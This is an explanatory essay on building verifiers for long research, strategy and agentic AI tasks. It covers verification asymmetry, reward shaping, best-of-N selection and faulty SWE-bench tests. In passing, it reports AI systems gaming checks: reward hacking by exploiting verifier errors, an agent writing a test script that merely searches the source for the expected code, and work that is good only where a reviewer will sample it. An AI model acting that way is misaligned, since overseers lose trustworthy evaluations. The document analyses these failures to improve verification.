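# Whether reliable verifiers can be built for long research, strategy and agentic tasks

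## What a verifier is and what long projects ask of it

A verifier is any procedure that judges or scores the quality of a piece of work. Examples include test suites, proof checkers, language models that grade essays, and human graders. AI developers need verifiers during training, when the verdict determines which attempts the system becomes more likely to repeat, and during use, when somebody has to decide whether to rely on the system's output.

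Some work is easy to verify. A finished sudoku can be checked quickly, however long it took to solve, by confirming that each row, column and box contains all nine digits. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (Jason Wei, 2025) opens with sudoku for this reason. A four-week study of whether a company should enter a new market is harder to verify. It might contain eighty pages of text, a financial model and a recommendation. A careful reader can confirm in an afternoon that the sums add up and that the cited reports exist, but nobody can quickly confirm that the company should enter the market, and the analyst who did the study may not know either.

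The generator is the model or agent whose work the verifier checks. A verifier can make two kinds of error: accepting bad work (a false positive) or rejecting good work (a false negative). *The Verification Horizon*, by Alibaba's Qwen team (2026), reports both in programming tasks built from real software repositories. One task was to fix an import failure, but its tests ran unrelated plasma-physics calculations, so a program could pass with the fault still in it. In another, the tests expected a message containing a typo, so correct programs failed for not reproducing it.

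The afternoon's check of sums and citations is a partial verifier, because it settles only some of the requirements. It is useful as long as nobody takes correct sums to mean that the whole study is right.

### Two gaps with one name

People often say that checking work is easier than producing it, and they call the difference the generation–verification gap. The term has at least two meanings, one about effort and one about quality.

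Some of the better figures comparing the time needed to check work with the time needed to produce it come from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks take an experienced professional seven hours on average, and a few take weeks. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) restates the benchmark's figures as 404 minutes to produce a piece of work and 109 to review it, so review takes about 27% as long as production. The gap is real but far smaller than for sudoku, and it limits how much time automation can save. If a person reviews every output, the speedup cannot exceed the unaided time divided by the total time spent instructing the model, waiting for it and checking its work. Lijo puts this limit at 3.6 times for GPT-5 on these tasks, even if the model never erred.

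Expert judgment is expensive and still uncertain. When Patwardhan and colleagues had experts compare finished pieces of work side by side, each comparison took over an hour, and the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time.

The time saved by checking work instead of doing it by hand also means little until one knows what the check catches. Lijo imagines two analysts who get the same AI draft of a one-page brief that would take ninety minutes to write by hand. One reads it against the company filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other accepts it because it looks good and finishes in six, leaving both wrong figures for somebody else to find.

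The quality gap measures how much better the output becomes when a verifier picks among several attempts. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, give it an exact definition:

$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

Here *f* is the generator, *g* is the verifier, and *J* is the average true quality of the output. The verifier's score for an attempt is $\hat u_g$, and *w* turns that score into a weight, for instance one for attempts above a threshold and zero for the others. The gap is the average quality of what the verifier keeps minus the average quality of everything the generator made. If 40% of a model's answers are right, and 55% of the answers that survive the filter are right, the gap is 15 percentage points. The gap is zero for a verifier that picks at random and negative for one that scores confident wrong answers above right ones.

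This version of the gap depends on the generator and the verifier as well as the task. Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per problem on two sets of mathematics questions, using open models of the time, and had models grade the answers. Very small models gained nothing from grading their own answers. When one model graded another's answers, the gap grew with the strength of the verifier and shrank with the strength of the generator. A stronger generator's remaining mistakes tend to be subtler, so a verifier that was good enough a year ago may add little when paired with a newer generator.

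*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) uses "generation-verification gap" differently from Song and colleagues, who use it for what a verifier gains. It defines the gap as the share of problems where at least one attempt is correct, minus the share where the verifier picks a correct one. A smaller gap is better under this definition, while a larger one is better under Song and colleagues' definition.

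### How a verdict becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning uses a verifier's verdicts to change the model. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes one common method, group relative policy optimization. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and the verifier scores each one. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides the result by the spread of the scores. Attempts with a positive result become more likely, and those with a negative result become less likely. If two of eight attempts pass, each pass counts for about +1.7 and each failure for about −0.6. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing.

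The algorithm receives only the scores, so a false positive gets the same +1.7 as a real success. In the simple case that Rad and colleagues model mathematically, training still moves toward correct answers as long as the verifier accepts good work more often than bad. A verifier that passed 60% of good attempts and 50% of bad ones would still improve the model, but slowly. If the two rates are equal, learning stops, and if the verifier accepts bad work more often than good, training makes the model worse. Experiments with a small model on Python tasks matched this prediction, but the researchers injected the errors artificially. Real verifiers' errors follow patterns, which a generator can learn during training, and this is how reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task) starts.

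Learning from checkable rewards differs from the older method, learning from human preferences, in how it scores responses. In the older method, as *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) summarises it, people choose the better of two responses to the same instruction. Developers then train a separate reward model to give the chosen response the higher score, and use its scores to train the main model. With checkable rewards, a program computes the score directly by checking, for example, whether the answer matches the reference answer or the code passes its tests.

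According to the review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the hard part of learning from preferences is inferring what people value from noisy and inconsistent choices, while the hard part of learning from checkable rewards is finding any success at all when successes are rare. The review treats the two methods as complements, since a checkable reward usually captures only a narrow notion of quality. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, advises developers to make a task checkable wherever they can, though the checkable version may not be the task anyone wanted done.

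### What makes a task easy to verify

Wei lists five properties that such a task has:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking one solution takes seconds.
3. Scale: many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. Low noise: the verdict tracks the real quality closely.
5. Continuous reward: the check can rank solutions, and does more than pass or fail them.

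From these he derives what he calls verifier's law, that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He also makes a bolder forecast, that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. His main evidence is that nearly all popular AI benchmarks of the past decade had the first four properties, and that AI has so far solved most of those benchmarks. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because researchers choose benchmarks partly for being easy to grade, which leaves few hard-to-grade tasks on which the law could have failed. The law is better read as a sound rule of thumb about where progress comes fastest.

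The Qwen team want verifiers to be scalable, faithful and robust. Scalability means the signal is cheap enough to produce in the volumes that training needs. Faithfulness is how much of the user's real intent the signal reflects. Robustness means the verdicts stay faithful on unusual or adversarial inputs, and against a generator that keeps improving. In their view, most existing verifiers have two of these properties. Unit tests are scalable and fairly robust but check only a small part of the user's intent. Model judges are scalable and faithful, but a stronger model can exploit them. Expert review is faithful and robust but too expensive to use at scale.

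The two lists overlap a good deal. Speed and scale together make up scalability, and low noise is close to faithfulness. But robustness has no counterpart in Wei's five properties, which describe a check before anything has started optimizing against it. That omission is harmless for a sudoku but matters a lot for a market study, because a persuasive study can look much like a correct one.

The table scores four tasks on both lists, each with its most natural verifier. The scores are rough judgments and not measurements.

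| | Bug fix (test suite) | Formal proof (proof checker) | Research paper (expert reviewers) | Company strategy (business results) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | mostly | yes | partly | little |
| Speed | yes | yes | no | no |
| Scale | yes | yes | no | no |
| Low noise | partly | yes | partly | no |
| Continuous reward | little | no | partly | partly |
| Scalability | high | high | low | low |
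| Faithfulness | partial | high, if the formal statement is right | partial | partial |
| Robustness | medium | high | medium | medium |

Intellectual difficulty does not explain the pattern. A proof may be far harder to find than a passable strategy, but software can check it mechanically, without relying on anyone's opinion. For this reason, *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) calls a proof assistant a sound, deterministic verifier. The strategy scores in the middle for faithfulness because profit is close to what the company wanted. However, profit arrives years later and depends on luck, competitors and execution as well as the quality of the plan.

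### What length adds

A long-horizon task consists of many dependent steps and would take a skilled person from several hours to weeks. The first problem is that an error in one step can spoil the steps that depend on it. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and any error spoils the result, a fifty-step project succeeds about 60% of the time and a two-hundred-step project 13% of the time. Real projects succeed more often than this because people notice and repair mistakes along the way, but checking only the final result still doesn't show which step went wrong.

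The evidence a verifier needs is also spread across many sources. A single GDPval task can come with as many as 38 reference files. When an agent does the work, there is also a trace, which records its actions and what its tools returned, and the decisive mistake may appear only there. Often the evidence is unavailable. Of the 24 automated research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% released their code, but only 38% released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

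The specification, the written statement of what the work must achieve, is always less complete than what the person wants. This gap can go unnoticed in short tasks, but not in long ones. The Qwen team studied tasks in which an agent builds an entire software project from a description that covers functions and external interfaces but leaves most of the internal design open. A full test suite could therefore need hundreds of cases, and different designs break in different places. GDPval's tasks are easier than ordinary work in this respect, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge, because the prompts supply the full context. In a real job, finding out what the task is can take much of the effort.

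Outcomes also come late. Wei gives the example of a bison and broccoli diet, which takes a sentence to propose but would take years to test on a population. A decision to enter a market is even harder to verify, because the company enters once and never observes what would have happened if it had stayed out.

The last requirement is repetition. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in a passage that Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, argues that training on a task depends on practice, so it must be possible to reset the task, attempt it many times and reward the attempts. An agent might write a market-entry study in an hour, but checking it would still be slow. If GDPval's ratio of review to production held for four-week projects, which nobody has shown, a review would take about a week. At that rate, one reviewer would need about two and a half years to grade 128 attempts at one study,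 the number of attempts that Song and colleagues sampled for each mathematics problem.

### Reliable enough for what

Any verifier for long projects will make some errors, so "reliable" has to mean that its error rates are low enough for a stated use, such as selecting the best of several attempts, training a model, or trusting a result. A verifier can be good enough for one of these uses but not another.

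The Qwen team had several models grade whole software projects and compared the grades with the projects' own hidden tests. Qwen 3.7 Plus picked the best project from a small group 67% of the time, compared with 55% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But when the team used the same grades to filter out projects below a fixed mark, the projects DeepSeek kept scored slightly higher on the tests, 0.611 against 0.595. A filter for training data can discard good work as long as little bad work gets through. Reinforcement learning needs scores that rank attempts correctly and spread them apart, so a grader that marks everything low, even with good reason, gives the model almost nothing to learn from.

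Trusting a result is the most demanding of these uses, and whether that trust is justified depends on how much of the generator's output is good as well as on the verifier's error rates. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts 10% of bad work and wrongly rejects 10% of good work. If half of the generator's output is good, 90% of the work the verifier accepts is good. If only 10% of the output is good, half of the work the same verifier accepts is bad.

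How low the remaining error must be depends on the stakes. Lijo works through a case in which a fault takes five minutes to find on average and ten to repair, but wastes ten hours if missed. Checking is worthwhile unless fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are faulty. Showing with 95% confidence that a system is that good requires auditing 352 drafts in a row without finding a fault. In general, the number required is about three divided by the tolerable error rate. For one-page briefs, a company could do this in a few months. The tolerable rate for a market-entry study would differ, since faults there take longer to find and do more harm when missed, but at a week per audit, 352 audits would take one reviewer nearly seven years.

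## When checking costs less than producing, and when it does not

The seven-year audit follows from one measured ratio, in which review took about 27% as long as production. That ratio varies widely, from work that takes almost no time to check to work that takes longer to check than to redo. The usual argument that checking should take little work comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need.

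### Problems whose answers come with certificates

Complexity theorists sort problems by how the computing time grows with the length of the input. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input's length. The class NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have a short certificate, a piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. Cook (2022), in *The P versus NP Problem*, writes the condition like this:

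$$w \in L \iff \exists y\,\big(|y| \le |w|^k \text{ and } R(w,y)\big)$$

Here *w* is the question, *L* is the set of questions whose answer is yes, *y* is the certificate, and *R* is the checking relation, which holds when the certificate settles the question. The fixed number *k* limits how long the certificate can grow.

A list of sixty numbers has about a billion billion subsets, so a computer trying a billion per second would need about 36 years to test whether any of them adds up to a given target. Cleverer methods are far faster, but nobody has found one that is guaranteed to run in polynomial time. Checking a proposed subset takes at most 59 additions.

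Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker that can solve the problem quickly can ignore the certificate and solve it. Checking is therefore never much harder than solving for problems in NP. If P and NP are different, as most complexity theorists believe, checking is far easier than solving for some problems. Whether they differ is still an open question. OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs of an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP, in November 2026, but these do not automatically settle P versus NP, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

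People often take more reassurance about long projects from the theory than it justifies. A polynomial-time program can still be too slow to use. Cook's example is a program that needs *n*¹⁰⁰ steps, which no computer could finish even for an input of length ten. NP also requires certificates only for "yes" answers. The claim that a study contains an error has a short certificate, namely the page number and the correct figure. But a client wants to rely on the claim that the study contains no errors. That claim covers every page, and in general no one knows of a short certificate for such claims.

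The theory also assumes that the checking relation is given. Cook points out that if P equalled NP, and somebody found a practical algorithm, computers could find a formal proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short one. He says the same could apply to designing aircraft wings and composing music, to the extent that anyone can find an efficient algorithm for recognizing a good result. The whole difficulty with a market study is finding such an algorithm.

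### Wentworth's halting program

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that P and NP don't show verification to be easier in general. People who think a lot about P and NP come to feel that it is, but NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. They have learned only that verification is easier than generation among problems with easy verification, which Wentworth calls a much less impressive claim.

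His counterexample uses programs that halt, meaning they eventually stop running. Writing one is trivial, since a program that prints one word and stops will do. But Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts. For example, a program could search for an exception to an unproved conjecture about whole numbers and stop if it finds one. Anyone who could tell whether that program halts would have settled the conjecture.

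Rice's theorem, which generalizes Turing's result, shows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. The theorem still allows an algorithm that answers correctly for many programs and returns "don't know" for the rest.

A program with no loops and no recursion always halts, and software can easily confirm that a program has neither. The right evidence can also make checking easier. The newsletter Computer Things notes that a halting program can come with the certificate "it halts in *N* steps", which a checker tests by running the program for that many steps. This may take a very long time if *N* is huge, but it requires no insight. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato prove a version of Rice's theorem for tools that examine software. They also make precise the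 common belief that finding true statements about a program is harder than checking statements already supplied.

Several readers raised this point against Wentworth in the comments. His generator provides a program without the reasoning behind it. One reader gave a cleaner example. Multiplying two large primes is quick, but confirming that a large number is the product of exactly two primes appears to require factoring it. If the person who did the multiplication also provides the primes, checking is quick too.

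The same choice arises in real projects. An agent can deliver a forecast as a single number, or it can include the spreadsheet formulas, the source of each input and the code that produced it. Including these takes the agent little extra work, because it already has them, and may save the reviewer days of reconstruction. However, they only help the reviewer check the arithmetic, not the forecast's assumption that customers will switch brands.

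### Sending unclear work back

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, commented on Wentworth's post that most people's intuition comes from everyday life and has little to do with NP. For example, reviewing a paper is easier than writing one. Investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit, and people can tell that software is useful to them without being able to write it.

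He compares the halting example to a request for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Anyone can satisfy it with a twelve-inch pile, but judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments and some philosophy about what "tall" means. The person who asked for the sand can avoid the problem by asking for a taller pile. Likewise, a judge who receives a program whose halting depends on a deep question of logic can reject it and ask for another, so the judge only has to rule on clear cases.

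This is a strong reply for much of the work in a long project. The strategy is to accept more false negatives in return for fewer false positives, which requires extra attempts. If a reviewer finds only one good study in four clear enough to accept, the company needs about four good studies to get one accepted. That could be worthwhile when an agent writes them in an hour. Websites already use a similar strategy. As another commenter observed, most of them accept a restricted format from visitors instead of raw HTML, because harmless HTML is hard to tell from harmful HTML.

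Sending work back until it is easy to check only works if a clear version of the good answer exists. A reviewer can return a sales forecast that lacks a source and get one with a source. But repeated revisions to a study can't make it obvious that the company should enter the market, because the facts that would make it obvious don't exist yet.

Wentworth answered that borderline cases were never the main problem, because a verifier has to work on any input it might receive, and an adversary will look for inputs that fool both the verifier and the person behind it. He wrote that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. If missing one carried a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that nobody would be competent to write papers either if including an error carried the same penalty. He argued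 that a meaningful probability of catching a problem is enough for delegating work.

Security provides the strongest examples of both cases. An attacker can hide one flaw anywhere in a large program, so the defender has to inspect all of it. But confirming a flaw is usually quick once someone has pointed it out. Christiano therefore proposes using other AI systems to point out flaws, an idea that debate methods develop further. One commenter doubted that this would work, because a helper that keeps finding problems never shows that none remain. The asymmetry is the same as in NP, since there is a certificate for the presence of a flaw but none for its absence.

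Neither side offered much evidence. Christiano asked for an example of a software flaw that is hard to confirm even after someone points it out. Wentworth answered that people would mostly fail to notice such cases, so not having seen any proves little, and he suggested looking for them among the entries to a contest for obscure C programs. Christiano replied that he had looked at some results from a contest for C programs with hidden malicious behaviour, and that laypeople could recognize the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. He also proposed looking at cases where the truth eventually comes out, since a person who claims to have found a vulnerability can prove it by breaking in. That is a fair test for software, but a claimed flaw in a business plan cannot be proved this way.

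### Flaws nobody thinks to look for

Wentworth returned to the subject in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, using his own possessions as an example. He expects that if he picked one at random, such as a keyboard, a refrigerator or a pair of flip-flops, and researched it in depth, he would usually find a flaw that made his life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. He wouldn't have noticed the flaw before because he didn't know what to look for, so the manufacturer would have had no reason to fix it.

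One critic objected in the comments that this shows only that verification isn't easy, while the original claim was that it is easier than generation. Building a better refrigerator from scratch is harder than noticing the flaws in an existing one, so those flaws don't count against the claim.

The objection is right, and it separates two things that a buyer of AI work might want to know. A company deciding whether to delegate a study cares about relative cost: is reviewing the agent's version cheaper than writing its own? A company deciding whether to bet on the study cares about what the review misses, and here Wentworth's refrigerator is a real worry. (The two researchers' larger disagreement is about whether people can judge AI-written alignment research, which raises further problems.)

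Another comment made a different point, about a shopper who wants the refrigerator that is best by their own long-term values. Nobody can write down a checking relation for this, even with unlimited computing power, because neither what shoppers say nor what they buy matches what they would value on reflection. A later commenter concluded that it's misleading to call such a choice a problem outside NP, because that suggests it only needs more computation. It isn't a computational problem until someone specifies what counts as a right answer. Large parts of research and strategy lack such a specification, and complexity theory gives no reason to expect checking them to be either easy or hard.

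### Typical output and output selected to pass

Ordinary selection can have the same effect as Wentworth's adversary, even without a scheming machine. If a company generates thousands of market studies and keeps the one its verifier scores highest, it selects for whatever raises the score, including the verifier's mistakes.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) puts a number on the mildest form of this. In its simulation a verifier's scores have a correlation of *ρ* with true quality, and somebody picks the top-scoring attempt out of *N*. The true quality of the pick, measured in standard deviations above the average attempt, is then

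$$\rho \cdot \mathbb{E}[\text{max}_N]$$

where the second factor is the expected height of the best of *N* random draws. With 4,096 attempts that factor is about 3.6. A perfect verifier would therefore gain 3.6 standard deviations, and one with a correlation of 0.5 gains about 1.8. In the simulation the weaker verifier achieved 50.2% of the perfect one's gain.

Half the gain is still a good result, but the chosen attempt scored around 3.6 and was worth only 1.8. The same verifier would score a single attempt picked at random too high about as often as too low. Somebody who measured the verifier's accuracy on ordinary output, and then trusted its score for the chosen attempt, would badly overestimate that attempt's quality.

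The formula also assumes that the correlation holds for extreme scores as well as ordinary ones, but training against the verifier can break that correlation. For this reason *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, like the Qwen team, argues that verifiers should be robust as well as accurate and cheap to run. According to the paper, verifiers with all three properties exist today only for formally grounded work such as proofs, program execution and games. Even that list is generous, because running a program reliably shows whether the tests pass, but the tests may have nothing to do with the fault, as the Qwen team's import-failure task showed.

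A reviewer who checks the citations on the first ten pages of an eighty-page report learns something about the other seventy if the agent was equally careful throughout. After many rounds of keeping only reports that pass this review, the first ten pages will be free of citation errors, but checking them will teach the reviewer very little about the rest.

### What a full check costs

A rough model helps to show which parts of a check become expensive as a project grows. Suppose the work has *n* parts. A reviewer spends *c* minutes on each part by itself and *d* minutes on each pair of parts to see whether they are consistent. Preparing the check takes *F* minutes, spread over *m* attempts at the same task. The cost of checking one attempt is then

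$$C = \frac{F}{m} + cn + d\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

The middle term covers local checks, such as whether a cited page supports the sentence that cites it, and grows in proportion to the length of the work. The last term grows with the square of the length, because doubling the number of parts roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

The table excludes preparation time and uses invented but plausible figures. It assumes that producing a part takes 48 minutes, checking it takes five minutes, and comparing two parts takes half a minute.

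| Parts | Producing | Local checks | Comparing all pairs | Checking as a share of producing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 hours | 1.7 hours | 1.6 hours | 20% |
| 50 | 40 hours | 4.2 hours | 10.2 hours | 36% |
| 100 | 80 hours | 8.3 hours | 41.3 hours | 62% |
| 200 | 160 hours | 16.7 hours | 165.8 hours | 114% |

Beyond about 173 parts, the full check takes longer than redoing the project, but few real projects need every comparison. If each of the 200 parts depends on five others and the agent lists these links, a reviewer has at most 1,000 comparisons to make, and the whole check falls to 25 hours, or 16% of the work. Good structure, such as keeping every shared assumption in one table, makes a project faster to check. The shorter check works only if the list is complete, because a damaging contradiction may lie between two parts that nobody thought were connected.

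Some work takes about as long to check as to do. Wei's example is adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking the sum means doing the addition again. He thinks some data-processing programs are similar, because following someone else's code takes as long as writing one's own. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) extends this to research that AI agents do for a scientist. To verify the result, the scientist has to work out what the analysis should have been, compare each step with that, and decide whether each difference is harmless or a mistake. A scientist who does the analysis without an agent gains that understanding along the way. The paper concludes that inspecting the agent's work takes nearly as much labour as producing it would have.

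This is an argument rather than a measurement, and the 27% in GDPval is evidence against it. But GDPval's tasks average seven hours and come with their full context, and the argument should be weakest for tasks like these.

Besides taking more work, having a second agent solve the whole problem again can produce a different answer, and somebody then has to find out which is right. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), which describes a team of cooperating agents, warns that a verifier no more capable than the generator can add a second chain of errors this way. To avoid doing everything twice, it deliberately keeps verification narrower than generation, with verifiers that try to refute one stated claim or locate one missing citation. Similarly, when several attempts at one task are available, *VeriHarness* (2026) looks for evidence to settle the claims on which they disagree. It also challenges the claims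 on which they agree, since copies of one model can share a mistake.

Some work takes more effort to check than to produce. Wei cites Brandolini's law, that refuting nonsense takes ten times as much energy as producing it, and notes that fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing the essay.

AI makes this situation more common by making production cheap. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model the economy as a race between the cost of automating a task, which falls with computing power, and the cost of verifying it, which limited human time and slow feedback keep high. They predict a growing zone of work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, where companies have a private incentive to deploy the output unchecked. The model is theoretical and depends heavily on the assumption that human verification stays expensive,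 but it raises the question of whether to compare checking with production by an AI or by a person. If an agent finishes the 160-hour project in one hour, a 25-hour check takes 25 times as long as the agent did, but less than a sixth of the time a person would have needed. Delegating the work therefore still saves time, and the number of projects a company can safely delegate depends almost entirely on how many it can check.

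### Preparing the check in advance

Preparation is the part of checking that a developer can control best. Wei observes that some advance research can make a laborious check trivial. An answer key does this for a mathematics competition, as do thorough test cases for a programming exercise. Sometimes preparation helps only a little. If the task is to name a Dutch soccer player, a list of famous ones would settle many answers, but the checker would still have to look up an obscure name.

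Whether building a check saves time depends on how often it will run. Suppose a test suite takes 40 hours to write and one minute to run. Writing it for a single 160-hour project adds a quarter to the project's time. Over 1,000 attempts at the same project, the writing time averages 2.4 minutes per attempt, so each verdict takes about 3.4 minutes in total. If the alternative is a 25-hour review by hand, and the suite checks the same things, the suite takes less total time from the second attempt onward.

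This makes a good verifier easier to justify for training a model than for using one. A developer training a model has it attempt the same task many times, so the work of building the verifier is spread over all the attempts. A company that wants one market study has only one attempt to check, and next year's study will cover a different market. Some preparation carries over, such as a tool that checks quotations against their sources, but working out what a good answer for this market would look like takes the most effort and mostly has to be repeated. Reuse also multiplies mistakes, since a fault in the suite will affect all 1,000 verdicts.

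### Checking a sample

When a full check costs too much, a reviewer can examine some steps at random. For a project of *N* steps, of which *K* are faulty, the chance that a sample of *s* steps includes at least one fault is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{N-K}{s}}{\binom{N}{s}}$$

If a project has 200 steps and ten of them are faulty, a reviewer who checks 51 steps at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one fault. At five minutes a step, this takes a little over four hours, while checking every step takes nearly seventeen. If only one step is faulty, the chance of finding it equals the share of steps checked, so the reviewer must check 190 of the 200 to have the same 95% chance.

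These figures hold only if the reviewer recognizes every fault on sight. If they recognize only 80% of the faults they look at, the chance of catching at least one of the ten drops from 95% to about 90%. The chance of catching the single fault is at most 80%, even if they read everything.

A reviewer also learns much more from a sample about whether to reject a project than about how to repair it. On average, the 51 sampled steps contain two or three of the ten faults. If the agent corrects those and resubmits, seven or eight remain, and the next reviewer needs a larger sample to have the same chance of finding one. The sample also has to be unpredictable, because an agent that knows the reviewer will check only the first ten pages of the report can get those right and neglect the rest.

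Spot checks suit work in which each fault does a little harm, such as a bibliography or a large set of data labels. Christiano's standard, a meaningful probability of catching a problem, is enough for such work. Spot checks work poorly when one fault can ruin the whole result. A comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* describes a product that works only if all 100 workers do their parts correctly, on a project too expensive to test repeatedly. If the product fails, finding the faulty part is a large project in itself. A 200-step market-entry study falls in between. Most of the steps could be slightly wrong without changing the recommendation, but errors in a few, such as the estimate of what customers will pay, could reverse it. A sensible reviewer would check every one of these critical steps and sample the rest, but identifying the critical steps takes someone who understands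 the market.

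## Software tests as verifiers

A software test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Programmers were writing such tests long before AI could write code, and large projects accumulate thousands of them. Developers who train coding agents can reuse these tests as verifiers.

### Making a verifier from a finished change

The raw material is the pull request, a proposed change to a project's code that other developers review before they merge it. A pull request often answers an issue, which is a written report of a bug or a request for a feature, and often includes new tests. The issue can then serve as an agent's instruction and the tests as the verifier. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Universe*, describe how the Qwen team automates this:

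1. A language model splits the change into the fix and the tests. Pull requests without tests drop out.
2. The pipeline restores the code to its state before the fix and adds the tests.
3. An agent installs the software that the project needs and writes a script to run the tests. If the tests are hard to run directly, it can write a new one.
4. The script has to fail on the old code and pass once the agent applies the fix. Otherwise the agent sees what went wrong and tries again.

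These retries raised the share of pull requests that yielded a working verifier from 82.6% to 94%. The Qwen team started with 33.3 million pull requests and ended with 807,693 tasks. *MEnvAgent* (2026) also describes the requirement that tests fail before the fix and pass after it.

A script can tell the old code from the fixed code without testing anything. One agent wrote a script that only searched the source files for code that the fix should contain. Such a script would also accept a program that contained the expected code but didn't work. The team therefore has a language model read each script and reject any that doesn't run the program. On 320 sample pull requests, Claude Opus 4.5's scripts told the old code from the fixed code 85% of the time, but only 78% also passed this check.

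Even when the script does run the program, the validation shows only that the tests can distinguish the unfixed code from the code with the developer's own fix. The unfixed code is unusually easy to reject because nobody has tried to fix anything in it. An agent's submission differs from both versions, and it remains unknown whether the tests would accept a correct fix written differently or reject one that is only half right.

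The method also needs a finished fix. A company that wants a new feature can write tests first and confirm that they fail, but it can't confirm that a correct program would pass them, because it has no working version yet. The project's older tests can still show whether the new code breaks existing features.

### How often the tests are wrong

The best-known benchmark of this kind is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem has tests that should pass only after the fix and regression tests that should pass before and after it, and the model is shown neither. OpenAI chose the 500 problems in 2024, after three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidates for unclear instructions and unfair tests.

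OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) audits part of a benchmark whose problems OpenAI had selected itself. It covers 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and a second team rechecked every fault they reported. At least 59.4% of the 138 problems had serious faults in the tests or the description.

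The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that accepted only one way of writing the solution. One problem was to make a diagramming tool read Python's type annotations. Its tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct program that used another name crashed before the tests could run. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. One such problem came from a pull request that fixed three bugs, and its tests covered all three although the description mentioned only one.

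The 59.4% applies to problems that a strong model often failed, not to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500 if the rest are sound. OpenAI's choice of sample also makes the audit good evidence about false negatives but weak evidence about false positives. An overly strict test makes models fail, which puts the problem in the sample, while an overly lenient one lets them pass, which tends to keep the problem out.

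Some models still passed the faulty problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that the description didn't call for, and in its written reasoning the model recalled the parameter from the project's later history. Passing such a problem therefore depends partly on memory. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed".

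SWE-bench Pro has longer tasks. According to *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), the benchmark's makers ran the tests on the reference solutions several times and removed any tests that gave inconsistent results, and human reviewers then removed irrelevant ones. But in July 2026 OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains where the estimate comes from. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. In one review of the flagged tasks, agents investigated and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review with five engineers per task, 249 were judged broken, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had let through, so the true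 share could be higher.

This audit also looked for lenient tests. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the fault engineers chose most often was low coverage, meaning that an incomplete solution could pass. The figure for the agents was 4.1%. The best models had by then reached a pass rate of 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that pass rate must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark.

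*The Verification Horizon* describes a model judge that the Qwen team built to find such faults automatically. The judge reads the instruction and the tests, explores the code and runs commands. The team compared its verdicts with human labels using F1, a score out of 100 that falls with both false alarms and misses. Across five versions, the judge scored about 91 to 95 on whether the instruction was clear, but only 75 to 81 on whether the tests matched it. An unclear instruction is often obvious, for example when it refers to a private chat, whereas finding a mismatch requires working out from the code which behaviour the tests cover. The judge scored best on mismatches when it could also see the original developer's fix.

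The judge is weakest at catching mismatches, which is where it would be most useful, since both of the main faults in OpenAI's first audit were mismatches. Filtering tasks with it still helped. Bad tasks were much more common among those a Qwen model never solved, which are useless for training it, than among those it usually solved. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on SWE-bench Pro and a multilingual benchmark, but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified. These gains are somewhat uncertain, since OpenAI found many broken tasks in two of the three benchmarks.

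### What the people who maintain the code think

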